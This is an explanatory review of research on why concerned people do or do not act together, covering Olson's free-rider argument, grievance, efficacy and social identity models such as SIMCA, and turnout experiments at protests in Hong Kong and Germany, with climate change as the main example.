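# Social identity, group efficacy and collective action: evidence from environmental movements and what it implies for AI risk

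## Why do people who share a concern so often fail to act together?

Collective action is anything a person does as a member of a group to improve the group's situation or reach its goal. It includes marches, petitions and campaigns, as well as a letter that one member writes alone on the group's behalf. Social psychologists study it mostly by asking people which groups they feel part of, what they think those groups can achieve, and whether they would join in. Much of the recent research concerns climate change, but it also bears on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In both cases, far more people worry about the problem than act on it.

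Far more Americans worry about global warming than campaign on it. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), an April 2026 survey of 1,068 American adults by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, found that 66% were at least somewhat worried about global warming and 29% were very worried. Among the registered voters in the sample, 2% were taking part in a campaign to persuade elected officials to act. Another 10% said they would "definitely" join one, and 19% said they "probably" would. Concerned people are thus much easier to find than a constituency, meaning people who see an issue as theirs and will act on it together.

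Climate change is not unusual in how few concerned people act together. Across 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, a steady 6–7% of people said they had joined a lawful demonstration in the previous year, according to *Collective Action* (Klandermans, 2015), an encyclopedia article by one of the field's main researchers.

### Free-riding

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree on both the goal and the means. Social scientists had long assumed that they would, much as one person acts on a private interest.

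Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, used the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. A farmer who pays no dues to the organization lobbying for the tariff still gets the higher price, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. So a farmer who thinks only of personal gain keeps the money. Sharing in the result while leaving the effort to others is called free-riding. The same problem arises with clean air, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, one person's decision to pollute less changes too little for anyone, including that person, to notice.

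Olson argued that small groups can sometimes act together, because each member gets a large share of the benefit and the members can bargain with one another. He thought large groups need coercion or "selective incentives", which are rewards and penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. One of his main cases was the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby. Its associated businesses sold insurance and other services mainly to members, and its membership seemed to grow fastest when its policies were least popular. Olson concluded that farmers joined for the services.

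The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, the thesis is false, since some people march for goals that would benefit everyone. Klandermans objects that Olson explains why people stay away but does poorly at explaining why anyone comes. Selective incentives do not fully solve this problem, because somebody has to pay for them, and collecting that money raises the free-rider problem again. Olson's model also assumes that people decide alone, with no friends to consult and nobody to hold them to a promise.

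Olson was more careful about the theory's limits than many who cite it. He calls it insufficient for philanthropic lobbies, which speak for people other than their own members, and suggests that psychology or social psychology might explain mass movements better. He adds in a footnote that if people expect an infinite benefit, as believers in a utopia may, even a minute share of it could justify contributing. Climate campaigners, who often act for future generations or for people in other countries, look more like these exceptions than the farmers.

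Free-riding is only one reason people don't take part. Klandermans and Oegema, who studied a mass demonstration by the Dutch peace movement in the 1980s, identified four. Some people don't sympathize with the movement, some never hear from it, some aren't motivated to go, and some want to go but run into a barrier. Olson's free rider falls into the third group. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) report that, in that study, nobody the organizers failed to target took part. In the American survey, 69% of adults said that they rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends, so many worried people may seldom meet anyone who could ask them to take part.

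### Grievance

An older answer starts from anger at unfair treatment. Hardship alone is a poor predictor of protest, and research on American soldiers in the 1940s suggested why. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, a 2008 review by Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, reports that military police, who were promoted slowly, were more satisfied than air corpsmen, who were promoted quickly. The police did not compare themselves with the airmen, so they did not feel deprived.

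The theory of relative deprivation grew from this. In-Mind's *Complementing Individualism with The Social Identity Approach* defines relative deprivation as the experience of being denied something one feels entitled to. The comparison can be personal ("I earn less than my colleague") or between groups ("nurses earn less than they deserve"). A pooled analysis by Smith and Ortiz in 2002 found that deprivation on behalf of a group predicts collective action, while personal deprivation is a poor predictor. It also found that feeling deprived predicts action better than just noticing a disadvantage.

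The weakness of explaining protest by grievance is that grievances are much more common than protest. By the 1970s critics were arguing that nearly every society contains enough inequality to support a protest movement, so grievance cannot explain why one appears in a particular place or year. The same difficulty applies to global warming, which worries 66% of Americans, although worry is not quite the same as a sense of injustice.

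### Calculation

The critics' own theory, resource mobilization, focused instead on organizations. On this view, a movement grows when someone assembles the money, staff and contacts to run it, and people join when they expect to gain more than they give up. According to Klandermans, researchers stopped asking whether participants have grievances and began asking "whether aggrieved people participate".

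That left the individual's reasoning largely unexamined, and in 1984 Klandermans brought it back into the explanation. In this account, a person's motive to take part is how much they value the goal multiplied by how likely they think the action is to help reach it. Someone who cares enormously but sees no chance of success therefore has no motive of this kind. People's estimates of success depend on what they expect others to do. Those who expect few others to join a protest stay at home, and if enough people expect this, turnout is low.

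In Klandermans's account, people are more likely to take part when they expect a large turnout, whereas for Olson's free rider a large turnout is a reason to stay home. Both could be true of different people, or of the same person at different levels of turnout.

### Belonging

The third answer begins with laboratory experiments. The psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted people at random into two groups, on a trivial pretext, and asked them to divide money between anonymous members of each. Participants could not award money to themselves, but they still favoured their own group, and they cared more about beating the other group than about how much their own side earned. These real allocation decisions show how little it takes for people to behave as group members, but they do not show that people will join a protest.

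*An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) built social identity theory on these results. A social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. People want that part to be positive, and the theory describes three ways they respond when others look down on their group. One is to leave for a higher-status group, which helps only the person who leaves. Another is to change the comparison, either by choosing a worse-off group or by treating a despised trait as a good one, as the slogan "Black is beautiful" did. The third, competing directly with the dominant group, is the one that involves collective action.

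Which response people choose depends on how they see the situation. They are most likely to compete if the boundaries between the groups are closed, so that nobody can simply leave, and if the difference in status looks both illegitimate and unstable. The difference looks unstable when people can imagine it being otherwise, which Tajfel and Turner describe as having "cognitive alternatives". Their example is a football league, where the team that finished second does not accept that position as permanent because a new season is coming.

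It is unclear how far this applies to climate change. People who worry about the climate are not a low-status group in Tajfel and Turner's sense, and most of them could simply stop thinking about the subject. The need for an imaginable alternative applies better. The evidence on the theory's conditions is also thinner than its fame suggests. Van Zomeren and colleagues note that virtually all the studies they pooled concerned situations that met the conditions, so they could not test whether identity matters less when the conditions are not met.

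Later researchers refined the idea of identity. Group identification is how strongly a person feels tied to a group, and it varies widely among members of the same group. A politicized identity is identification with a group defined by a political struggle. Researchers expect identifying as a feminist to predict action for women's rights better than identifying with the social category "woman", because a politicized identity brings a sense of obligation to take part. Members of opinion-based groups share a view but not necessarily a social category. Climate movements draw on both politicized identities and opinion-based groups.

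### Four beliefs called "efficacy"

Researchers now call Klandermans's estimate of success "efficacy", a word that covers four different beliefs. *Group efficacy*, which many papers call "collective efficacy", is the belief that one's group can reach its goal by acting together. *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow* (Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren, 2024) measured it by asking people in Germany to rate statements such as "We can fight against climate crisis through joint actions" from 1 to 5. In the American survey, 46% of registered voters were at least moderately confident that people like them, working together, could affect what their local government does about global warming, and 37% were that confident about the federal government.

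*Participative efficacy* is the belief that one's own participation makes a difference to the group's effort. The German questionnaire asked whether "I as an individual can contribute meaningfully" to the shared goals of the fight against the climate crisis. A person can easily believe that the group can succeed without believing that their own participation makes a difference, as Olson's farmer does.

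*Personal efficacy* is the belief that one can carry out an action, or reach a goal, by oneself, such as cutting one's own household emissions. *Action efficacy* is the belief that a particular tactic works. Older studies often don't distinguish between these kinds of efficacy and group efficacy. Van Zomeren and colleagues' list of typical efficacy questions includes whether "together we can change" the problem, which is group efficacy, and whether a given protest would make the government more likely to change its plans, which is closer to action efficacy.

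### Reading the numbers

Most findings in this field are correlations, which measure how closely two things rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. By a common convention, about 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. In the first survey by Uysal and colleagues, of 325 people, willingness to take climate action correlated at 0.72 with identifying as a climate activist and at 0.29 with group efficacy. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common. Willingness to act shared about half its variation with activist identity and about 8% with group efficacy, so a "medium" correlation leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

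A standardized coefficient answers a slightly different question. It gives the expected difference in the outcome, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), between people who differ by one standard deviation on one predictor and are equal on the others. With a single predictor it equals the correlation. With several it usually shrinks, because the predictors overlap. In the German data activist identity and group efficacy correlate at 0.28, and with both in the calculation the coefficient for group efficacy falls from 0.29 to roughly 0.10:

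(0.29 − 0.72 × 0.28) / (1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.10

Group efficacy may still matter. If identifying with a group leads activists to believe it can succeed, that belief may be part of how identity leads to action.

A single survey cannot show whether confidence in the group makes people willing to act, because taking part may also build confidence, and having activist friends could produce both. Surveying the same people again later helps show which came first, but activist friends could still explain the link. Experiments address this problem by randomly assigning people to conditions that differ only in the supposed cause. Experiments on identity are scarce because, as van Zomeren and colleagues explain, people's attachments to groups are often too settled for a researcher to change. Some researchers instead remind participants of a group they already belong to.

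In the German project's first survey, people who thought climate catastrophe was more likely were also more willing to act, with a correlation of 0.51. But the project's two experiments found no causal link between perceived risk and collective action.

The findings also depend on who was surveyed. Uysal and colleagues recruited their first sample largely through psychology students' mailing lists and personal contacts, and the participants' average age was under 25. According to *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017), a study of recruitment to a national climate demonstration, few studies compare people who went to a protest with people who stayed away, because this requires questioning people both before and after the event.

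Most studies measure intentions, and people do less than they intend. In the American survey, 31% of registered voters said they would write to or phone officials about global warming if asked by someone they liked and respected, while 10% said they had urged officials to act in the past year. Intentions can still be informative. In a repeated survey of Dutch farmers, De Weerd and Klandermans found in 1999 that intentions to join demonstrations and blockades were good predictors of who took part two years later.

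## How does the social identity model of collective action work?

Grievance, calculation and belonging began as rival explanations of protest, and by the 2000s several psychologists had tried to combine them. Their models differed on whether all three motives matter, which ones cause the others, and whether identity motivates people directly or only by making them angry and confident. In a 2008 review, van Zomeren and colleagues proposed the social identity model of collective action (SIMCA) to try to settle these disagreements with data that other researchers had already collected. Many later models add to SIMCA or rearrange its parts.

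### The five paths

SIMCA links group identification, felt injustice and group efficacy to collective action with five arrows, each representing a causal claim.

One path in the model leads directly from group identification to collective action. People who identify strongly with a group tend to follow its norms, which in a protest group include protesting. A politicized identity also brings a sense of obligation to act. This path doesn't require people to be angry or to expect to win.

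Social identity can also lead to collective action through a sense of injustice. People who identify with a group are more likely to feel deprived on its behalf, and that resentment prepares them to confront whoever they hold responsible.

The other two paths run through group efficacy. Belonging to a group gives people with little power of their own a sense of strength, and people who think the group can win have a reason to join in. The second path is essentially Klandermans's calculation, except that in SIMCA a person's estimate of success depends partly on belonging to the group.

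The model has no arrow between injustice and group efficacy. Earlier theorists disagreed about this link. Folger, who worked on relative deprivation, argued that too much faith in the group makes people dwell less on injustice because they expect change to come with or without them, which is close to free-riding. Others argued that people feel anger more strongly when they have the power to act on its cause. Van Zomeren and colleagues predicted that injustice and efficacy are correlated only to the extent that both come from identification with the group.

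### What the pooled studies found

To test the model, van Zomeren and colleagues ran three meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. Across 182 effects, the average correlation with collective action was 0.35 for injustice (65 effects), 0.34 for efficacy (53) and 0.38 for identity (64), so each motive by itself shares 12–14% of its variation with collective action. Most of the underlying studies were correlational, and the outcomes ranged from approving of a protest to having joined one.

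Individual results vary widely around the averages, from −0.03 to 0.80 for efficacy and from −0.23 to 0.82 for identity. Some of this variation depends on what researchers asked. Anger and resentment correlated with collective action at 0.49, compared with 0.34 for the judgement that a situation is unfair. Identification with a movement, or as an activist, correlated at 0.43, compared with 0.34 for identification with the disadvantaged group as a whole.

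The advantage of politicized identity was one of the model's main predictions, and it held after controlling for whether the study was an experiment. But it is a little less impressive than it sounds, because someone who identifies with a movement has often already done something for it, and van Zomeren and colleagues accept that taking part can create the identity.

The correlations also seemed to depend on the kind of disadvantage. An *incidental* disadvantage comes from a particular event or decision, such as a new tax, a rise in tuition fees or a planned wind farm nearby. A *structural* disadvantage is part of how a society is organized, such as discrimination against women or an ethnic minority. Efficacy correlated with action at 0.39 for incidental disadvantages and 0.25 for structural ones. The gap was similar for injustice (0.41 and 0.28), but identity correlated with action about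 equally for both kinds (0.40 and 0.39).

Van Zomeren and colleagues explain the efficacy gap by noting that structural disadvantages are harder to change, since a more powerful group usually resists and the protesters have fewer resources. This explanation is incomplete. A hard task should lower people's confidence, but that doesn't necessarily weaken the link between confidence and action. The link would weaken if nearly everyone's confidence were so low that it hardly differed between people and so could predict little about who acts.

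The finding is also shaky. Only 13 of the efficacy samples concerned structural disadvantage, while 40 concerned incidental disadvantage. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after controlling for whether the study was an experiment, and disappeared after also controlling for the type of group. Many studies of incidental disadvantage questioned members of occupational groups, such as students or farmers, and efficacy predicted action unusually well in these groups (0.45). The difference may therefore be due to the kind of group, the kind of disadvantage, or both.

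Climate change involves both incidental and structural disadvantages. A planned coal mine is an incidental grievance, while a fossil-fuel economy is about as entrenched as any structural disadvantage. If the distinction holds, group efficacy should be a better predictor of who campaigns against a particular mine than of who campaigns for national climate policy, while identification should predict both about equally well. The 2008 data cannot be used to test these predictions.

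### From intentions to behaviour

All three motives are better predictors of what people say they will do than of what they do. The most extensive evidence comes from *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021), a meta-analysis of 1,235 effects from 403 samples and 123,707 people. Its online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, gives separate average correlations for intentions and behaviour, which the table shows beside those from 2008.

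| Motive | Intentions, 2008 | Behaviour, 2008 | Intentions, 2021 | Behaviour, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt injustice | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Efficacy | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Identification | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

In 2008, the drop from intentions to behaviour was no longer statistically significant once van Zomeren and colleagues controlled for the type of study. It was clear in the 2021 analysis, which had far more data. Efficacy shared about 16% of its variation with intentions and about 6% with behaviour. Identification was also more weakly correlated with behaviour than with intentions, but its drop was proportionally a little smaller.

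Even the figures for behaviour somewhat overstate the influence of the motives, because both analyses count people's own reports of their past actions as behaviour. If a survey asks people whether they marched last year and how confident they are now, it measures the supposed cause after the supposed effect.

### Adding up the paths

To examine how the motives work together, van Zomeren and colleagues used the 27 samples, with 3,084 participants in all, in which researchers had measured injustice, efficacy and identity at once. Identity correlated at 0.26 with injustice and at 0.19 with efficacy, and injustice and efficacy correlated at 0.12. All three correlated about equally with collective action, at 0.37 for injustice, 0.35 for efficacy and 0.34 for identity.

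They then ran a path analysis, which gives each arrow a standardized coefficient. The direct path from identity to action came out at 0.21. The paths from injustice and from efficacy to action were both 0.28. To find how much of identity's influence travels along an indirect route, one multiplies the arrows on that route:

- Directly: 0.21
- Through injustice: 0.26 × 0.28 ≈ 0.07
- Through group efficacy: 0.19 × 0.28 ≈ 0.05
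- In total: about 0.34

If the model's causal arrows are right, someone one standard deviation higher in identification should be about a third of a standard deviation higher in collective action. Most of that difference would remain if their anger and their belief in the group's efficacy stayed the same. About a sixth of it would come through group efficacy. The total effect matches the observed correlation of 0.34, but this is not evidence for the model, because the path strengths are fitted to reproduce the correlations as closely as possible.

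Group efficacy therefore predicts action well, but little of identity's effect on action passes through it. Identification shares less than 4% of its variation with efficacy (0.19 squared), so differences in people's confidence must come mostly from other sources, which may include knowledge of past victories or a realistic view of their opponents. A campaign that strengthens its supporters' attachment to one another should not count on this to convince them that they will win.

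Using the larger 2021 data set, *Coding Western vs. non-Western* reports a direct path from identity of 0.14, an indirect path through injustice of 0.14, and one through efficacy of 0.085. Efficacy's share of the sum rises from about a sixth in the 2008 figures to a little under a quarter, and less than half of identity's influence remains direct. These results fit SIMCA's account of identity as a source of the other motives rather better than the 2008 figures do.

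### What the test could have refuted

The 2008 model fitted the data well by the usual standards, and van Zomeren and colleagues concluded that it had more support than competing models. The strength of this evidence depends on what results would have counted against the model.

SIMCA has five arrows, and its four variables have six correlations between them, so only one correlation is left to test the model. Because SIMCA has no arrow between injustice and efficacy, it implies that they correlate only through identity, and the correlation should be 0.26 × 0.19 ≈ 0.05. The observed correlation was 0.12. In a sample of 3,084, that difference is too large to be chance, though most researchers would consider it small enough to accept. Perhaps perceived injustice and efficacy slightly increase each other, or share a cause that SIMCA omits.

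One competing model had no path from efficacy to action, another had none from injustice, and a third allowed identity to affect action only through efficacy and injustice. All three fitted the data clearly worse. This is good evidence that each motive predicts something the others do not, which had been disputed. But none of the competing models treated identity as the result of another motive. Those that linked identity to another motive either had identity influence that motive or left the direction open.

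The data could not have shown which way the causation runs. Suppose that confidence in the group leads people to identify with it, and that identifying with it then makes them angry. Like SIMCA, this chain implies a correlation of 0.05 between injustice and efficacy, and it would fit the 27 samples equally well. Van Zomeren and colleagues call it "quite likely" that researchers will also find evidence for the reverse relationships. In EMSICA, a later model, injustice and efficacy produce identity.

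They did try to show that the motives cause action, by separating out the studies that had manipulated a motive or measured it before the action it was meant to predict. They reasoned that if action strongly influenced the motives, ordinary surveys would pick up effects in both directions and show larger correlations than the studies designed to isolate one. The average effect for efficacy was 0.36 in both groups of studies. For identity it was 0.30 in the separated studies and 0.41 in the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

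This argument is weaker than it looks. The size of an experimental effect depends on how forceful the manipulation was, so its agreement with a survey correlation may be a coincidence. In the studies that only measured a motive before action, having activist friends could still have caused both the motive and the action. Identity is the one motive for which the two kinds of study differ noticeably, and there the surveys show the larger correlation, as we would expect if taking action strengthens identity. All these studies also concern only the links from motives to action, so they leave open whether belonging to a group makes people believe it can succeed, which is the claim that most distinguishes SIMCA from a simple list of motives.

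Later research has added surprisingly few studies that can show causation. In *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, only 30 of 820 effects allowed a causal interpretation, seven of them for efficacy and six for identity. The average effects were again respectable (0.40 for efficacy and 0.39 for identity), but with so few studies the plausible range for efficacy runs from 0.24 to 0.54. Fifty of the identity effects came from experiments, but since only six were causal, most of those experiments must have varied something else and measured only how identity correlated with action.

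A resource page for climate advocates already turns the 2008 findings of van Zomeren and colleagues into advice to "emphasize shared identity, injustice, and empowerment". The advice may well be good, but it assumes that a message can strengthen these feelings and that stronger feelings will lead to action.

### Moral conviction

The original SIMCA was a theory of disadvantaged groups, so it did not easily explain why people protest about harm to others. A later version of the model addressed this by adding a fourth motive, moral conviction, which is a strong and absolute belief that something is right or wrong, experienced as a self-evident fact. For example, a student may think a rise in fees is unfair but still be willing to bargain over the amount, whereas people who oppose abortion as murder are not looking for a compromise.

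Researchers had mostly studied moral convictions as a matter of individual character, which van Zomeren suggests in *Conviction's collective consequences* is one reason the subject had stayed separate from work on collective action. The extended SIMCA places moral conviction before the other three motives, so people who regard racial discrimination as absolutely wrong should be quicker to identify with a movement against it, feel angry and believe that the movement can succeed.

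*Integrating who “we” are with what “we” (will not) stand for* (2018) goes further and treats morality as part of identity itself. Its example is a ban on Muslims entering a country. People who see the ban as a violation of equality, including non-Muslims, may suddenly form a group with others who object to it, on the same side of a conflict.

The same paper criticizes researchers for nearly always asking how strongly people identify with a group and hardly ever asking what the group means to them. Two women may identify equally strongly as women, one with a traditional role in mind and the other with feminism, and a scale that measures only strength would give them the same score. The criticism also applies to "environmentalist", which can mean someone who blocks roads or someone who sorts the recycling.

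The evidence for moral conviction is mixed. Agostini and van Zomeren found that morality had a medium-sized relationship with collective action. They also found that all four motives applied to members of advantaged groups acting in solidarity with others, which makes the model easier to apply to climate campaigners. They called their new version the dual chamber model because it treats morality and identity as the two chambers of "the protester's beating heart".

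Yet adding morality did not help to predict who acts. According to *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, the original SIMCA, the extended version and the dual chamber model all explained about 27% of the variation in collective action. Morality did help to explain the other motives. Together with identity, for example, it explained 28% of the variation in efficacy. It isn't obvious why thinking something is wrong should make a person believe that a group can stop it. One possibility is wishful thinking. Another is that some people agree strongly with every statement in a questionnaire about their cause.

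The dual chamber model also fitted only slightly better than its predecessors, and not by every measure. One fit index that penalizes complexity was 0.68 for the dual chamber model, compared with 0.82 for the extended SIMCA. Researchers usually look for at least 0.90.

### Where the model travels

Much collective action now consists of signing, posting and donating online, which takes little effort. *Social movements and collective behavior* (da Costa, Páez and colleagues, 2023), a review of earlier reviews, lists a meta-analysis by Akfirat and colleagues that found a medium-sized association between social identity and participation across 46 studies of digitally mediated action, with 18,242 participants. Similarly, in the 2021 data, identification correlated at 0.45 with measures that included online action and at 0.39 with offline action, a difference on the border of statistical significance.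 For efficacy, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.36, which did not differ significantly.

Whether the action is violent makes more difference. Identification correlated at 0.41 with non-violent action, but at only 0.26 when the measure included violent acts. The correlation for moral conviction fell by about half, from 0.37 to 0.19, while the correlation for efficacy did not change reliably.

It is less clear how well the model works outside the West. Agostini and van Zomeren found that the strength of the identity motive varied with cultural values such as collectivism and acceptance of hierarchy, while the other three motives were consistent across them. But nearly nine in ten of the identity effects came from countries they classed as Western, including 69 from the United States. The paper's title describes the model as "potentially" cross-cultural, which seems right.

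### Sympathizers and activists

Van Zomeren and colleagues suggested in 2008 that first-time protesters and long-time activists may have different motives. They thought identification, anger and confidence would first bring people into action, and that taking part alongside other activists would then politicize their identity. After that, the identity itself should be the main motive and group efficacy should matter less.

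Pliskin, Wermser and colleagues (2025), in *A Unique Motivational Profile for Activists?*, looked at this difference in three correlational surveys with 1,343 participants. All three measured willingness to take part in future rather than behaviour. The first, on the 2015 American protests against police violence, compared 407 activists with 398 sympathizers. In the preceding year, 72% of the activists and 10% of the sympathizers had demonstrated against institutional discrimination. The other two covered only activists: 99 Jewish Israelis who opposed the occupation of Palestinian land, and 439 Americans who had joined the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020.

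The extended SIMCA explained 52% of the variation in willingness among the sympathizers. Among the activists, it explained 44% in the 2015 survey, 35% in the 2020 survey and 12% in Israel. At first glance, the model describes sympathizers better than activists.

Part of the gap may be a statistical effect. Activists resemble one another more than sympathizers do, and a motive that is strong in everyone cannot explain why some are more willing to act than others. The Israeli activists averaged 6.5 out of 7 for moral conviction, which leaves almost no variation to correlate with anything else. In the one direct comparison, between the two American groups of 2015, the path from group efficacy to willingness was nearly the same, at 0.21 for sympathizers and 0.19 for activists.

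The Israeli result is still hard to explain away entirely. These activists rated their group's chances of success at 3.4 out of 7, far below the American activists' 5.3 in 2015, yet they were more willing to take further action (5.3 against 4.2). Their confidence in the group was unrelated to their willingness to act. The estimate is rough because the 99 participants were recruited through personal contacts, a small and selective sample, but the result shows that people can carry on for years without much faith in success.

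Pliskin and colleagues proposed two more motives to explain such persistence. *Embeddedness* is membership of a network of activists, which they measured by asking people how many of their friends are activists and how often those friends invite them to take part. *Empowerment* is the sense of strength people get from acting together, whether or not the action achieves anything. Adding both to the model increased the variation it explained by 5 to 9 percentage points in the activist samples, but by only 1 point among sympathizers.

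Embeddedness was the more consistent of the two predictors, with a coefficient between 0.23 and 0.31 in every activist sample. Contrary to expectation, empowerment made no reliable difference among the Israelis but did predict willingness among sympathizers, who were expected to have too little experience of protest to feel it. One of the questions was whether people felt "part of a collective enterprise", which sounds much like identification.

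In the 2020 survey, adding the two new motives reduced the path coefficient for group efficacy from 0.20 to 0.04. Committed activists may care less about their chances of success than about the people who expect them to turn up. However, empowerment and group efficacy correlated at 0.72 in that sample, so the data gave little basis for separating their effects.

For sympathizers, embeddedness had no clear relationship with willingness once the other motives were in the model. Their average embeddedness score was 1.9 on a scale where 1 means no activist friends and no invitations, so the survey included very few sympathizers whom anyone had invited. The result therefore doesn't show that invitations are ineffective for them.

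## Why join if the group can succeed without you?

People who believe their group can succeed are more likely to take part in collective action, and in SIMCA that belief is one of their reasons for taking part. For someone who weighs only what they personally gain or lose, it looks more like a reason to stay at home. If the group is going to win anyway, a person who skips the march gets the same result without giving up any time. If everyone reasoned this way, group efficacy and participation would be negatively correlated.

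### The calculation

A self-interested person should join if:

rise in the chance of success × benefit of success > cost of taking part

Suppose someone would gain 1,000 from the group's success and lose 1 by taking part, measured in the same units. If they believe their own participation raises the group's chance of success by 0.0001, their expected gain is 0.1, which is less than the loss, so they stay away. If they believe it raises the chance by 0.005, their expected gain is 5, so they join. The break-even point is 0.001.

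This calculation doesn't include the group's overall chance of success. If a march needs at least 10,000 people to force a government to back down, one more marcher changes the outcome only if exactly 9,999 others come. Someone who thinks every number of others from 5,000 to 14,999 is equally likely has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, the .0001 above. Someone who has narrowed the range to between 9,900 and 10,099 has a 1 in 200 chance, or .005. Both give the march a 50% chance of succeeding without them, but only the second has a selfish reason to go.

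A third person, who is sure that at least 12,000 others will come, has no such reason, and neither does a fourth who is sure that no more than 8,000 will. So expecting more people can strengthen or weaken the case for joining, depending on whether it makes a close result more likely. In real crowds, people aren't told how many are needed. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024), a theoretical paper, models people who are unsure both of that number and of how many others might take part. Their incentive to join varies smoothly with their belief that they could make a difference.

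The paradox is sharpest for people who think the group *will* win whether or not they join. Questionnaires usually measure a weaker belief. For example, Uysal and colleagues asked what people can do through joint action, and someone can have great faith in joint action while expecting hardly anyone to turn up. That person doesn't expect a victory they could benefit from without helping. Part of the paradox may therefore come from reading "we can" as "we will". But this explains only part of it, because even someone who thinks success depends on mass participation can see that their own choice won't affect whether the masses turn up.

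### Participative efficacy as a solution

Psychologists had usually resolved the paradox by pointing to other motives, such as identity or anger, that could bring people out even when the calculation would keep them at home. In *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* (2013), Van Zomeren, Saguy and Schellhaas kept efficacy as the explanation but argued that people act on participative efficacy, the belief that their own contribution counts. This is roughly the first term in the calculation. If people who believe their group can succeed also tend to think that their own contribution counts, group efficacy will correlate with participation even though it gives nobody a selfish reason to join.

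In three correlational studies with different samples and contexts, Van Zomeren, Saguy and Schellhaas found that participative efficacy, the belief that one's own contribution will help the group succeed, predicted collective action over and above other motives. But taking part may also produce the belief, since people who have given time to a cause have a motive to think that their effort mattered.

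The belief that researchers measure also differs from the one in the calculation. A marcher could agree strongly with Uysal and colleagues' statement about contributing "meaningfully" and still put the chance of being decisive at zero, just as a violinist in the back row contributes meaningfully to a concert that would go ahead without them. High scores may reflect a sense of having a proper part in the effort, which is close to identification, rather than an estimate of one's effect on the outcome.

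Bamberg, Rees and Seebauer (2015), in *Collective climate action*, tested the idea on local climate initiatives, where one person's work is easier to see. They surveyed 652 students, 71 participants in a local climate protection initiative and 88 visitors to a climate protection event. In all three samples, social identity, participative efficacy and perceived behavioural control predicted people's intention to take part. Perceived behavioural control is the sense that taking part is within one's power, so it is a form of personal efficacy.

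The pattern held among people already involved in an initiative, which is encouraging because student samples often include few people with similar experience. But the two smaller samples allow only rough estimates. A correlation of 0.3 in a sample of 71 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.50, compared with 0.23 to 0.37 in a sample of 652. All three surveys were correlational and measured intentions.

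Studies rarely compare the different kinds of efficacy directly. Lucarini (2025), in *From who we are to what we are willing to do*, cites the 2013 studies as one of the few exceptions. In some surveys of climate protest, participative efficacy has no predictive value.

### When people learn that others are going

It is hard to tell from surveys whether confidence that others will take part makes people more or less likely to join them, because keen supporters tend both to take part and to expect others to. Two research teams avoided this problem by changing people's expectations about turnout.

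Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied Hong Kong's yearly 1 July march for democracy in 2016. A week before the march, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go. They also asked the students to guess what share of the others in the study planned to go and what share would actually go, and paid a small bonus for accurate guesses. About 17% of the students planned to go or were leaning that way. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure and let everyone revise their guesses about turnout. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone.

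The figure gave students who had guessed below 17% reason to expect a higher turnout, and they became less likely to march. It gave those who had guessed above 17% reason to expect a lower turnout, and they became more likely to march.

In *Free-Riding for Future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) used nearly the same design to study the global climate strike of 20 September 2019, the first to which the organizers explicitly invited adults. They recruited adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, and told a random two-thirds of them what share of respondents in their city were planning or inclined to go (about a third). The results closely resembled those from Hong Kong.

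| | Hong Kong, 2016 (Cantoni and colleagues) | Germany, 2019 (Jarke-Neuert and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 1,234 students | 1,510 adults |
| Average expected turnout among them, before the information | 14% | 25% |
| Turnout they later reported | 3% | 11% |
| Effect of the information on expected turnout, if the person had guessed too low | +4.5 points | +4.2 points |
| Effect on expected turnout, if the person had guessed too high | −9.5 points | −5.5 points |
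| Change in own chance of attending per extra point of expected turnout | −0.55 points | −0.67 points |

Game theorists call decisions *strategic substitutes* if people become less likely to act when they expect more others to act, and *strategic complements* if they become more likely to act. The decisions in these two experiments were substitutes, whereas Klandermans's account, in which people stay at home because they expect a low turnout, requires complements.

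The Hong Kong estimate depends on very few people, since only 37 of the 1,234 students marched. Among those who had guessed too high, the published percentages correspond to 18 marchers out of the 248 students who received the figure and 1 out of the 113 who did not. The estimate would be quite different if a handful of students had decided otherwise. The similar German result is especially useful because about 166 people in that sample took part.

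Both studies relied on people's own reports of whether they went, and the German team asked eleven or twelve weeks after the event. Cantoni and colleagues checked for dishonesty by comparing answers to direct questions with answers collected by a method that conceals what each person said. Students were no more likely to support independence for Hong Kong when their answers were hidden, but support for political violence rose by 17 percentage points. The students seem to have been frank about anything short of violence, which would include a peaceful march. A wish to please the researchers would probably have biased the results in the opposite direction to the one found, because telling people that an action is popular sounds like a hint to do it.

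Party activists behave similarly. *Political Activists as Free-Riders* reports an experiment with a major European party during a national election. When canvassers learned that more colleagues would be canvassing than they had believed, they planned to do less canvassing and did less. Even people committed enough to canvass for a party can therefore free-ride.

### A correlation with the wrong sign

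In the German data, people who expected a higher turnout were slightly more likely to have gone (a rank correlation of 0.09), presumably because enthusiasm for the cause and friends who were going led some people both to attend and to expect a crowd. A survey alone would have suggested that expecting others to come encourages people to join. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues could see that it made people less likely to go only because they had changed some people's expectations at random.

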